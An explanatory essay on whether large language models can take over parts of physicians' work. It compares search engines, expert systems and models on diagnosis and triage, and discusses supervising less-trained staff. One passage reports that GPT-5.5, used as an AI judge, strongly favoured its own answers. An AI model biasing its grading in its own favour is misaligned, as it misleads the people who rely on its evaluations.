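# Large language models, clinical expertise and the work of physicians

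## The argument, and what clinical work consists of

Large language models are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best known of them, in November 2022, patients have asked these programs about their symptoms and physicians have consulted them about cases. Physicians, economists and investors disagree about how much of a doctor's work the programs can take over. A program on a screen cannot feel a swollen abdomen, so somebody has to be with the patient even if the program supplies all the medical knowledge. One proposal is for people with less training than physicians to see patients with a program's help, while physicians supervise. Whether this would work depends a good deal on what physicians do, most of which can be seen in a single visit.

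### One visit, task by task

Suppose a 55-year-old man comes to a clinic with chest pain that has come and gone for two weeks. The physician begins with the history, which includes both what the patient reports and what the physician draws out by asking. The physician has to ask because the man does not know which details matter. In a 2025 *New Yorker* essay that Harvard Medical School reposted, the physician Dhruv Khullar gives some typical questions for chest pain, such as whether it comes on with eating, walking or lying in bed, and whether leaning forward makes it better or worse. Pain on walking suggests that the heart is not getting enough blood. Pain after meals or in bed suggests acid reflux, and pain that eases on leaning forward suggests inflammation of the sac around the heart.

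The physician then does a physical examination, which consists of looking, touching, tapping and listening. It began when the man came in, as the physician saw how he walked and whether he was short of breath. Now the physician feels his pulse, listens to his heart and lungs, and presses on his ribs, because pain that returns when the ribs are pressed probably comes from the chest wall.

By this point the physician has a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. The physician makes this list by starting with many possible conditions and ruling out those that do not fit. The list also guides the choice of tests. An electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, is quick and cheap, while a scan of the coronary arteries takes longer and costs more. A test is worth ordering mainly when its result could change what the physician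 does next.

The next part is management, which covers the tests, treatment, referral and follow-up that come after the diagnosis or alongside it. The most pressing part of management is triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. This man might need an ambulance, a cardiologist's appointment within the week, or a month of acid-suppressing tablets. The physician then has to explain the choice to him. A poor explanation can undo all the earlier work, for instance if he hears "probably reflux" and ignores a much worse pain on Saturday. Finally, the physician is accountable for the result. If the man goes home and has a heart attack, his family will want to know who made the decision, and a licensing board or a court may too.

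Real visits are less orderly, because a finding on examination can send the physician back to asking questions, and many visits never arrive at a single diagnosis. Khullar recalls training in a veterans' hospital where nearly every patient had some mix of emphysema, heart failure, diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure. The work was to treat one condition without aggravating another, since draining fluid to relieve the heart can easily dehydrate the kidneys. Sometimes the doctors treated a breathless patient for three diseases at once, sent him home better, and never learned which had caused his breathlessness.

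The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Physicians and Surgeons*, lists much the same duties, including taking histories, examining patients, planning treatment and answering patients' questions, and adds keeping charts. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the investor Vinod Khosla use a narrower list in an August 2026 commentary for the medical journal *JAMA*, which Khosla Ventures reposted. They name five "cognitive medical tasks": eliciting relevant information, establishing a differential diagnosis, specifying tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at all five. Their list omits physical examination, explaining the result, and taking responsibility for it.

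The American Medical Association emphasizes what such lists leave out. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports on the association's framework, which holds that individual tasks will change while the physician's "enduring responsibilities" stay much as they are. Those responsibilities include human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of the technology. It is hard to say what clinical judgment consists of beyond making good decisions on tasks like the five that Emanuel and Khosla name. Still, the two lists partly cover different things, and a model could do very well on the *JAMA* list without doing much of what the association has in mind.

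### Search engines and language models

A search engine returns a ranked list of documents that match the words typed into it. A search for "chest pain" returns pages listing causes from a pulled muscle to a heart attack. The reader has to judge which pages to trust and then work out which cause fits the particular patient. Medical training exists in large part to teach the second skill.

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers by producing likely words one after another. A user can type in a full account of the man, his pain and his electrocardiogram and get back a differential diagnosis for him in particular. KevinMD's *The limits of large language models in clinical practice* (2026), an article on a website for physicians' writing, argues that models predict language and "are not clinical reasoning engines". That contrast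 is too hasty, because predicting the last line of a solved case may take something much like solving it, and how well a given model does this has to be tested.

### Who might be in the room

In the United States, physicians typically spend four years in medical school after a bachelor's degree, then three to nine years in internship and residency, treating patients under supervision. Every state requires a licence. Once trained and licensed, physicians diagnose, prescribe and treat on their own authority.

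Two other American professions come close to this. A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with at least a master's degree. Many work independently, and in most states they can diagnose, order tests and prescribe, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nurse Anesthetists, Nurse Midwives, and Nurse Practitioners*. A physician assistant also typically has a master's degree, from a course of at least two years, and examines, diagnoses and prescribes under a physician's supervision. In some clinics, especially rural ones, the physician is present only one or two days a week, according to the bureau's *Physician Assistants*.

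Kenya relies heavily on clinical officers, who hold either a degree or a diploma that usually takes three years. Under Kenya's *Clinical Officers (Training, Registration and Licensing) Act*, licensed clinical officers may examine, diagnose, order laboratory tests and imaging, prescribe, and perform procedures within the scope of their training. That covers nearly every task in the visit above. They must also complete a one-year internship, according to Business Daily's *Clinical officers to seek fresh licences in war on quacks*, and the Act requires three years' work under a senior colleague before they can open a private practice. The Clinical Officers Council, which regulates the profession, dates clinical officer training to 1928 and has registered more than 25,000 people. Tanzania's clinical officers train for three years after secondary school, according to *We were like tourists in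 the theatre*, a study of how the country prepares staff for caesarean sections.

Medical assistants are much further removed from physicians, though people easily confuse their title with "physician assistant". Some take a course of one or two years, and others start with a high school diploma and learn on the job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Assistants*. They interview patients, record histories, measure blood pressure and help with examinations. In California they need no licence, and the Medical Board of California's *Medical Assistants* bars them from diagnosing, treating, or doing anything that "requires assessment". They may measure and record the reaction to a skin test, for example, but may not interpret it. A supervisor, who may be a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant, has to be in the building, and the physician remains responsible for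 using unlicensed staff properly.

Community health workers are the hardest group to describe because the job differs so much between countries. In the United States they typically have a high school diploma and brief on-the-job training. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Community Health Workers* lists their duties as outreach, coaching, basic screening and first aid. In Rwanda they treat sick children. *Nationwide implementation of integrated community case management of childhood illness in Rwanda* describes a five-day, 31-hour course in which nurses teach them to confirm malaria with a rapid test, check for pneumonia by timing a child's breathing, and use written rules to work out doses of specific drugs by age.

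The Rwandan programme is an example of task shifting, the movement of clinical tasks from more-trained to less-trained staff, and it shows that this can be done without AI. Physicians and health officials wrote down a small piece of medical knowledge so precisely that a villager with 31 hours of instruction could apply it. Paper rules work for three childhood illnesses, but they would hardly work for the man with chest pain, whose possible diagnoses are too many and too dependent on one another to fit on a chart. The hope is that language models can help with cases like his roughly as the chart helps with a feverish child.

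### The argument in six premises

*Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), by the economist David Autor, argues that AI might help more workers make some of the decisions now reserved for elite experts, for example in medical care. Many people expected computers to flatten hierarchies at work by making information plentiful. Autor thinks this did not happen because information is only an input to decisions, and elite experts continued to make the decisions. Autor calls the thesis "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

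1. Much of clinical expertise is knowledge and reasoning that people can put in words.
2. Search engines delivered documents and left the user to apply them.
3. Language models apply the knowledge to the case.
4. Examination and perception still need someone with the patient.
5. That person need not be a physician.
6. A physician can supervise several such people.

If all six hold, physicians can move away from seeing every patient and towards supervision, hard cases and responsibility.

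The word "much" in the opening premise could weaken the argument. Physicians also have tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully state in words, such as the sense that a child looks ill before any measurement is abnormal. The argument still holds if this knowledge is a small extra. But if physicians rely on it to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, a worker who lacks it may not know when to call for help.

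Combining a model's reasoning with a less-trained person's observations raises a similar difficulty, because the model works from a description. Suppose the worker listens to the man's chest and misses a heart murmur. The model then reasons, perhaps perfectly, about a man without a murmur, and so does the supervising physician who reads the notes. Neither can easily catch the error. Whether the person in the room needs to be a physician therefore depends on which findings matter and how much training it takes to notice them. Autor is cautious on this point, limiting the prospect to workers with "complementary knowledge". A clinical officer plainly has a good deal of that knowledge, but it is much less clear whether a medical assistant has enough.

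The supervision premise depends partly on how many workers one physician can supervise. Suppose a visit takes the worker *t* minutes, the physician's review takes *r* minutes, and the physician also sees a fraction *p* of the patients in person for *h* minutes each. The physician then spends *r* + *ph* minutes per visit on average, and can supervise at most *t* / (*r* + *ph*) workers. With made-up figures of 20 minutes for a visit, 4 for a review and 20 for each of the one in ten patients who need a physician, one physician can supervise 20/6, or a little over three, workers. If a safe review means taking the history again, *r* rises towards 20, the ratio falls below one, and the clinic pays two people for one person's work. The premise therefore requires reviews that are short but still catch mistakes, although shortening a review makes mistakes harder to catch.

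Some who accept the early premises reject the conclusion. Emanuel and Khosla think models are so capable that having a physician check them is likely to worsen their performance, which would remove the reason for putting physicians in charge of review. The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion for the opposite reason, insisting that doctors remain central to care.

### What it would mean to replicate expertise

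Writers on both sides speak of AI replicating, or failing to replicate, a physician's expertise, and they do not always mean the same thing.

They may mean that a model gives the same answers as physicians on a test. Such a test usually consists of vignettes, short written descriptions of patients that call for a diagnosis or a treatment decision. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, likens these studies to licensing examinations because both isolate complex reasoning, but acknowledges that the studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of practice. McDuff and colleagues, who tested a model on published teaching cases, warned more bluntly that such performance "in no way reflects a broader measure of competence in a physician's duties" (quoted in Mayo Clinic Platform's *Large Language Models Inch Their Way Toward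 Competence*, 2024). That may be too modest, because physicians spend much of their working day reasoning from written records.

A stronger claim is that patients do equally well. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji answers the *JAMA* commentary with the health researcher Avedis Donabedian's scheme for judging care, which separates structures (staff, equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what becomes of the patient). A correct diagnosis is part of the process, and the man with chest pain can get one and still die because he never collected his tablets. Hospitals measure processes because they expect good ones to lead to good outcomes, but Ranji sees medicine's long experience with such measurement as a reason for caution about the commentary's prediction.

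The strongest claim is that a model is equally competent at all the tasks of a visit, including examining the patient, explaining, and taking responsibility for what follows. Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a San Francisco physician known as a diagnostician, was referring to the gap between narrower abilities and this broader competence when he told Khullar that keeping a Japanese-English dictionary in a desk does not make someone fluent in Japanese.

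Either of these claims can be true without the other. A Rwandan child with malaria may recover just as well after a village health worker's treatment as after a physician's, though the worker could not do the rest of a physician's job. The proposal to pair less-trained staff with models does not require a model with all of a physician's competences, because one person does the examination and another takes responsibility. It does require good results for patients, and whether results are good depends on the care patients would otherwise get. The fair comparison is with patients who see a physician in a city with plenty of doctors, but with patients who see nobody in a district that has none, so the same arrangement could fail in the city and pass easily in the district.

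## Medical knowledge found by searching and medical knowledge learned by a model

The argument for pairing less-trained staff with models depends on models being able to apply medical knowledge. With search engines, readers had to do that themselves. Patients could find a great deal of medical writing for two decades before ChatGPT, but few of them learned to diagnose from it. If a model only finds the same writing faster, there is little reason to expect a clinic worker who uses one to do better.

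### One headache, searched and described

A 70-year-old woman has had a headache for three weeks. Her jaw aches when she chews, and yesterday the sight in one eye dimmed for a few minutes. Together these details suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries of the head that can cause blindness within days unless a doctor starts steroids.

Before a woman of 70 searches for the cause of her headache, the search engine has already copied billions of web pages and built an index that lists the pages containing each word. When she types "headache", the engine finds the pages containing that word and sorts them, using clues such as where the word appears and how many other sites link to the page. Newer engines also match phrases with similar meanings. She then has to choose among the pages. If she adds her other symptoms, a page on giant cell arteritis may well appear near the top,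 but she may not think to mention her jaw pain if she has blamed it on a tooth. Pages about dental abscesses, migraine and stroke will also match her words, and their order doesn't show which illness a woman her age is likely to have.

A physician weighs the details against how common each illness is. Suppose, using made-up figures, that one in 10,000 adults with a headache has giant cell arteritis, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that being 70 multiplies those odds by 10, jaw pain on chewing by 20, and a brief loss of sight by 5. If the three details are independent, the odds become 1,000 to 9,999, or about one chance in 11. No single detail would have made the disease likely, but the combined chance is high enough to act on the same day because the disease can cause blindness.

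A language model instead relies on training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text well. Case reports are easier to predict if those numbers reflect which diseases go with which findings, so training tends to build in such patterns. Afterwards the model has only these numbers and no library of pages to search. When the woman types in her story, the model processes all of it together, so "headache" beside "jaw aches when I chew" leads to a different answer from "headache" alone. It then produces a list of conditions specific to her, ideally with giant cell arteritis at or near the top. However, the model does not explicitly multiply odds, and it learned from text in which rare diseases appear far more often than they do among patients in a waiting room.

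### Why frightening pages come first

A search engine's ranking does not depend directly on how common an illness is. Hospitals and charities write a great deal about brain tumours, and almost any page on the subject mentions headache. Hardly anyone writes at length about headaches from a day without coffee.

White and Horvitz (2008), in *Cyberchondria*, measured the effect at Microsoft. They counted how often three explanations for headache appeared alongside the symptom in the top 100 results of the company's search engine. Brain tumour accounted for 26% of the mentions, the same as caffeine withdrawal, and tension for 48%. In a sample of 40 million web pages, brain tumour accounted for only 3%, so ranking made it more than eight times as prominent. Even 3% is far too high, given that about one American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a year. For muscle twitches, half the mentions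 in the search results were of ALS, a fatal nerve disease with about one new case a year for every 55,000 people. In Microsoft's separate health search, which drew on established medical sites, neither disease had a measurable share of the mentions.

White and Horvitz used "cyberchondria" to mean worry about common symptoms that grows without good reason as people read on the web. To measure how often this happened, they studied the browsing records of 8,732 people who had agreed to share them and had searched for one of 12 common symptoms. People moved from the symptom to a serious illness or a more alarming version of the complaint in 5.3% of the 11,158 search sessions, and to a harmless explanation in 7.4%. The real rates were probably much higher, because when the researchers read 250 of the sessions their software had marked "no change", they found that it had missed an escalation in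 nearly a third. If the errors in that sample were typical, about 33% of all sessions escalated and 25% moved to a harmless explanation.

White and Horvitz acknowledge that browsing records cannot show whether a person was frightened or just curious. Their survey of 515 Microsoft employees gives slightly more direct evidence. About four in ten had at some point worried that they had a serious condition when they had none, and one in five said that searches on ordinary symptoms often or always led them to pages about serious illness.

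### Searching for a diagnosis

Doctors could diagnose many difficult cases with the help of a search engine. In *Googling for a diagnosis*, Tang and Ng (2006) used Google to search for diagnoses in 26 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. Without looking at the answers, they chose three to five search terms from each case, read the first few pages of results, and wrote down up to three diagnoses that seemed to fit. They found the right diagnosis in 15 cases (58%).

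The two doctors did much of the diagnosing themselves. They searched for unusual combinations such as "cardiac arrest sleep", because common words would have returned too many results. One was training in respiratory and sleep medicine and the other was a rheumatologist, and they admitted that they sometimes recognized the disease before they searched. They wrote that Google "does not 'suggest' a diagnosis", so they chose the diagnosis that fitted best. They expected searching to fail for illnesses with vague symptoms and for common illnesses with unusual symptoms, and they expected patients to do worse than doctors.

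In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave each of 5,000 American adults one of 48 vignettes, each under 50 words and in simple language, and asked them to imagine it was happening to a close relative. Participants named up to three possible diagnoses and said how urgently the relative needed care. They then searched the internet however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

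The share of people with the right diagnosis among their three rose from 49.8% before searching to 54.0% afterwards, a gain of 4.2 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come simply from thinking again, since nobody answered twice without searching in between. Most people, 85%, kept their original diagnosis, while 9.6% went from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong. Triage did not improve, with 74.5% correct before searching and 74.1% after. Anxiety did not rise either, which counts against the fear of cyberchondria, but only weakly, because participants were imagining an illness in an imaginary relative. By 2019, when the study took place, search engines were also displaying health information from major medical centres.

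Medical students gain more from searching. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students* (2025), students in Japan answered 63.6% of diagnostic questions correctly without Google and 76.2% with it, a gain of 12.6 points. This gain is only roughly comparable with the one Levine and Mehrotra found, because the questions differed, but Tang and Ng would have predicted the difference. Searching helps most when readers already know enough to choose search terms and reject the wrong pages, so it is a poor way to give medical judgment to people who lack it.

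### The same 48 cases given to a model

In 2023 the same research group gave the 48 vignettes to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT with no special medical training. The researchers tested it on each vignette 47 times, each time first showing it a different one of the other vignettes with its solution. They took the three most frequent diagnoses as its answer. OpenAI's engineers confirmed that the vignettes had not been in GPT-3's training data. The researchers compared its answers with those the lay people gave after searching and those 21 primary care physicians gave from experience alone.

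| | Right diagnosis among top three | Same, emergencies only | Right triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people after searching | 54% | 43% | 74% |
| GPT-3 | 88% | 75% | about 70% |
| Physicians | 96% | 94% | 91% |

On diagnosis, GPT-3 scored 34 points higher than lay people with a search engine, who had gained only 4 points by searching. Both were given the same description of a few dozen words. This is the best direct evidence that applying medical knowledge to a described patient differs from finding it, and that even an early model could apply it. The comparison slightly overstates GPT-3's advantage, because pooling its 47 attempts smooths out bad guesses, while each lay person had one attempt. It also tests the model without a lay person using it. The people who wrote the vignettes had already picked out the facts that mattered, and in a later Oxford trial lay people who consulted models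 did no better than a control group.

The triage results were quite different. The figures in the table are for a choice between same-day care and care that can wait. Half the vignettes belonged in each category, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-3 did about as well as the lay people, and *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues, 2024) describes it as "significantly inferior" to the physicians. Its mistakes included advising prompt care for half of the cases that needed no doctor. GPT-3 could identify an illness and still misjudge its urgency, while many of the lay people recognized urgent cases they could not diagnose.

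Short vignettes stopped being much of a test of diagnosis soon after GPT-3. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (2023) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, put the right diagnosis first in 44 of 45 vignettes. Physicians did so in 41, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of the physicians' errors were on minor complaints, such as mistaking constipation for a dangerous folding of the bowel.

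Progress on triage is harder to judge because researchers score it in different ways. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025) compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with the online symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service. In a small set of vignettes, both models sent all five emergencies to hospital. The symptom checker, which follows fixed rules, sent four and referred the fifth, a patient with a sight-threatening eye condition, for a phone call with a nurse. Both models advised more urgent care than necessary for a patient with a kidney infection.

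Newer models have done less well on larger tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave exactly the expected level of urgency in 77% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 71% and Grok 4.1 in 63%. In high-risk cases, where delaying care is dangerous, ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 4 of 50 answers, Gemini in 8 and Grok in 11.

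Triage of real patients is harder still. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the emergency physicians' urgency level 61.7% of the time. The physicians' own judgment was the standard, and physicians often disagree about urgency, so the other 38.3% were not necessarily mistakes. Matching an exact level on a five-level scale is also harder than choosing between "today" and "not today". But 61.7% is well below these models' scores on diagnosis, and a less-trained worker needs to know the urgency at least as much as the diagnosis.

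Lay people are better at recognizing emergencies than problems they could treat themselves. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024), which used vignettes written to resemble the cases people really bring, they recognized 79% of emergencies but only 35% of the problems they could have treated themselves. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) cites a review that found moderate average accuracy for symptom checkers, language models and lay people. A model's advantage over an untrained person is therefore much smaller in triage than in diagnosis, and in some tests it may not exist.

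### When the two tools merge

A user who types symptoms into a search engine today may see a summary written by a language model above the links, and chatbots search the web before they answer. Because one product can now retrieve text and then apply it, the contrast is between these two operations rather than between products.

In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) tested search engines and language models separately and together. They put 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether dexamethasone is a good treatment for croup, to four search engines and seven models. The search engines' results gave the right answer 50–70% of the time, against about 80% for the models. Much of the gap came from pages that gave no answer either way. Among pages that did answer, 80–90% were right. Simulated users who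 skipped the pages without an answer still made somewhat worse decisions than the models.

The questions involved no patient, so they tested whether each tool had the relevant knowledge but not how well it could apply it. The models' lead was modest on these questions and large on the vignettes, which required applying knowledge to a particular person. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) makes the related point that retrieving knowledge is not the same as reasoning reliably about a case.

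The models' answers also varied with the wording of the prompt. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 68% on one set of 50 questions, even when the prompt steered it towards reputable sources. Among other mistakes, it suggested that evening primrose oil may help eczema, contrary to the medical consensus. When asked whether bleach can prevent COVID-19, models warned against drinking it, although the question was about disinfecting surfaces.

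Fernández-Pichel and colleagues then gave the models passages that Google had found. This helped the weakest model most, raising its accuracy on one set of questions from 36% to over 70%. The models rarely failed when given three correct passages, but their accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong, sometimes on questions they could have answered unaided. A model that searches the web can therefore pick up errors as well as facts, and present both in the same confident tone.

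### Invented facts and visible sources

Search engines have the clear advantage of showing where each result came from. Models can state things that no source supports. When researchers testing GPT-3 asked it about smoking in pregnancy, one of its answers was that smoking was safe. Later models are far less likely to make such a crude error, but they still sometimes make unsupported claims.

Mendel and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, surveyed 2,002 Americans in early 2024, when many chatbots gave no references or gave false ones. Nearly all used search engines for health questions, and about a third used large language models. Among 281 people who used both, search engines got higher ratings for usefulness, but trust in the two was about equal. The authors suggest that visible sources may be one reason for the higher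 ratings. Visible sources protect only people who look at them, though, and White and Horvitz cite a survey in which three-quarters of Americans who searched for health information did not consistently check its source or date.

Most medical chatbots now attach references, which solves part of the problem. If a model writes that giant cell arteritis calls for steroids, a reader can follow the link and check. But a model can also be wrong about the patient, for instance by giving weight to a symptom she never mentioned. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) warns that answers may sound convincing when the details of the case do not support them. A reference cannot expose this kind of error because it does not describe the patient. Somebody has to compare the answer with what she said. A health worker who cannot do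 that is relying on the model to apply medical knowledge to the patient, a step that search engines used to leave to the reader.

### General models and medical ones

A tool built for medicine might be safer than a general chatbot if the problems are invented facts and poor sources. The best-known such tool, OpenEvidence, answers physicians' questions from the medical literature. The company estimates that about 40% of American physicians use it. Two studies in June 2026 compared it with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

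Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports on a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence and a rival tool from UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. In part of the study, three AI models judged answers to 500 questions from standard tests. Reviewers objected that general models may have seen those questions in training, so the team added 100 questions from physicians and had 12 physicians grade the answers. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the team had concealed a competing interest, but Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures.

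*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with general models that could search the web, using 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. A group of 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which tool had written them. Each tool's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence had its widest lead, 39 points, on the quality of its sources.

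There are several reasons to discount that lead. OpenEvidence ran the survey and supplied the questions, which came from people who had already chosen its product. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Longer answers tended to win on accuracy, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one 83% of the time. On questions from an independent test, OpenEvidence still came first, but its accuracy score fell to +14.

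Feng and colleagues also repeated the exercise with AI judges, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. This casts some doubt on the AI-judged half of the NYU study, but not on the half that physicians graded. Each study drew on a different pool of questions, so the most likely explanation is that each kind of tool does best on the questions its own users tend to ask. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, divides his own use roughly along the old line between finding knowledge and applying it. He told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

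The label "specialized" can also be misleading, because some medical products are general models with extra software around them. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one called Doctorina, in which OpenAI's o3 acts as the doctor, GPT-5 writes the final recommendations, and smaller OpenAI models handle translation and references. The maker adds the routing between the models and the instructions for each. These additions can be very useful, but the medical knowledge comes mostly from the general models.

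### Programs that applied knowledge before

Computers could apply medical knowledge to a patient before large language models existed. In the 1980s a laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital built DXplain, a program that holds profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and ranks them against a patient's findings. Unlike a search engine, it accounts for how common a disease is.

In 2024, members of that laboratory compared DXplain with two language models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) used 36 difficult unpublished cases, so that the models could not have learned the answers. Each program could list up to 25 diagnoses. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct one in 26 cases, GPT-4 in 23 and Gemini 1.5 in 21, differences that could be due to chance. DXplain can also show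 which findings support each diagnosis. When it ranked a torn aorta too low, the researchers could trace the error to the weight it gave to three weeks of chest pain, and nobody can correct a language model that precisely.

However, DXplain could not read the case narratives. Six physicians first had to mark the findings in them, and two of the authors then translated these into the program's fixed vocabulary of about 6,100 terms. The models were given the narratives unchanged. A clinic worker with the headache patient would have to find the right entries for her jaw pain and dimmed sight before DXplain could help, and leaving one out could cause the program to miss the diagnosis.

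The claim that "search never could" is true of a plain list of links but false of computers in general. Doctors could use such a list to reach a diagnosis, but they had to weigh the patient's details against one another themselves. Language models removed the need to choose good search terms or code the findings, which makes them usable by people with little training. The models still depend on someone to notice the jaw pain and mention it.

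## Reasoning about a written case

A model can use only the facts that somebody gives it. Even if a health worker has noticed and written down everything that matters, the model must still reason from those facts to a decision. Two prominent studies of this ability, both published in April 2026, seem to contradict each other. In one, a model diagnosed emergency patients from their records better than two experienced physicians did. In the other, 21 models usually failed to list the right set of possible diagnoses.

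### From findings to a decision

Clinical reasoning takes more than remembering facts. A patient in Boston with a blood clot in the lungs improved at first and then got worse, and the doctors suspected that the medication was not working. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, a model that read the records suggested a different explanation, the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. This explanation turned out to be right.

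To reach the diagnosis, a physician has to put a condition that nobody has mentioned on the differential diagnosis, weigh its danger as well as its likelihood, and choose a test that will distinguish it from the others. An ultrasound scan of the heart might do that here. A blood test for inflammation probably would not, because a clot and an inflamed heart can both make the result abnormal. When the result arrives, the physician revises the list and decides on treatment. More blood thinner might help with a clot but could cause bleeding around an inflamed heart. A student who knows all these facts may still not think of lupus.

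### Hard cases as the standard test

In a 1959 *Science* article, Ledley and Lusted proposed testing diagnostic computers on difficult clinical cases, and researchers have done so ever since. Their favourite source is a series of case conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. In each conference, an expert physician receives the patient's history and first test results and argues for a diagnosis in front of colleagues. According to *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), the case generally ends with a definite diagnosis confirmed by pathology. The conferences are convenient for testing a program because the cases are hard, the answers are known, and researchers don't need to recruit patients. Researchers can also compare programs built decades apart on the same kind of problem.

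Solving these cases differs from ordinary medical practice, though. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built a test from 7,102 of the conferences. They call the cases "highly curated and information dense" and note a bias towards rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones. If a published case mentions that the patient keeps parrots, that detail is probably relevant to the diagnosis, whereas in a clinic it usually isn't.

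### Five experiments on paper

The study that favoured the model, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), came from a group centred on Harvard and Stanford. It tested OpenAI's o1 series, which works through a problem at length before answering. Five of its six experiments used written cases and o1-preview, a version from September 2024.

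The first experiment used 143 of the hospital conferences. Two internists graded each of o1-preview's lists of diagnoses on the Bond score, which runs from 0 (nothing close to the right diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list). The lists included the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. The model also chose the next diagnostic test in 136 of the cases. Its choice was correct in 87.5% of them and unhelpful in 1.5%.

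The other experiments reused cases that physicians and GPT-4 had answered in earlier studies. The physicians in the last two rows of this table could consult ordinary resources such as web searches.

| Cases | Measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of the hospital conferences | Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | 88.6% | 72.9% | no figure |
| 20 teaching cases, in four stages | Perfect score for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
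| 5 management cases | Median share of points | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median share of points | 97% | 92% | 74% |

The physicians in the teaching cases were fully trained attendings. Residents did worse, with 16 perfect scores out of 72. The R-IDEA scale used for these cases gives up to 10 points for how well someone summarizes the case, lists possible diagnoses, explains them and considers alternatives. The researchers also measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which could kill or maim, each initial list included. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attendings or residents.

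On the six unpublished cases, the model's lead of about 20 points over physicians fell just short of statistical significance, which is unsurprising with so few cases. Another experiment used five primary care scenarios to test estimates of probability, such as the chance of disease before and after a positive test. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and its estimates varied much less than those of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It did clearly better than these clinicians on only one scenario, which concerned poor blood supply to the heart.

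News reports focused on the management scores, which were 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians. A critical letter to *Science*, reproduced in full in allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the scoring rewards long lists. One question about unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for needless tests. A CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as screening for food insecurity. For a patient with Crohn disease in one of the hospital conferences, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful". The letter also objects that the physicians' scores came from earlier publications, with different graders.

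These are good reasons not to take the 55-point gap at face value, but they don't explain all of it, because GPT-4 was scored on the same lenient checklist and got only 42%. In practice, a plan with 30 tests would be expensive and sometimes harmful, and a scoring system that doesn't account for this measures thoroughness more than judgment.

### Could the model have remembered the answers?

A model that had read one of the published case conferences in training could recall the answer without reasoning. OpenAI finished gathering o1-preview's main training text in October 2023, so Brodeur and colleagues compared cases published before and after that date. Accuracy was 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance (P = 0.59).

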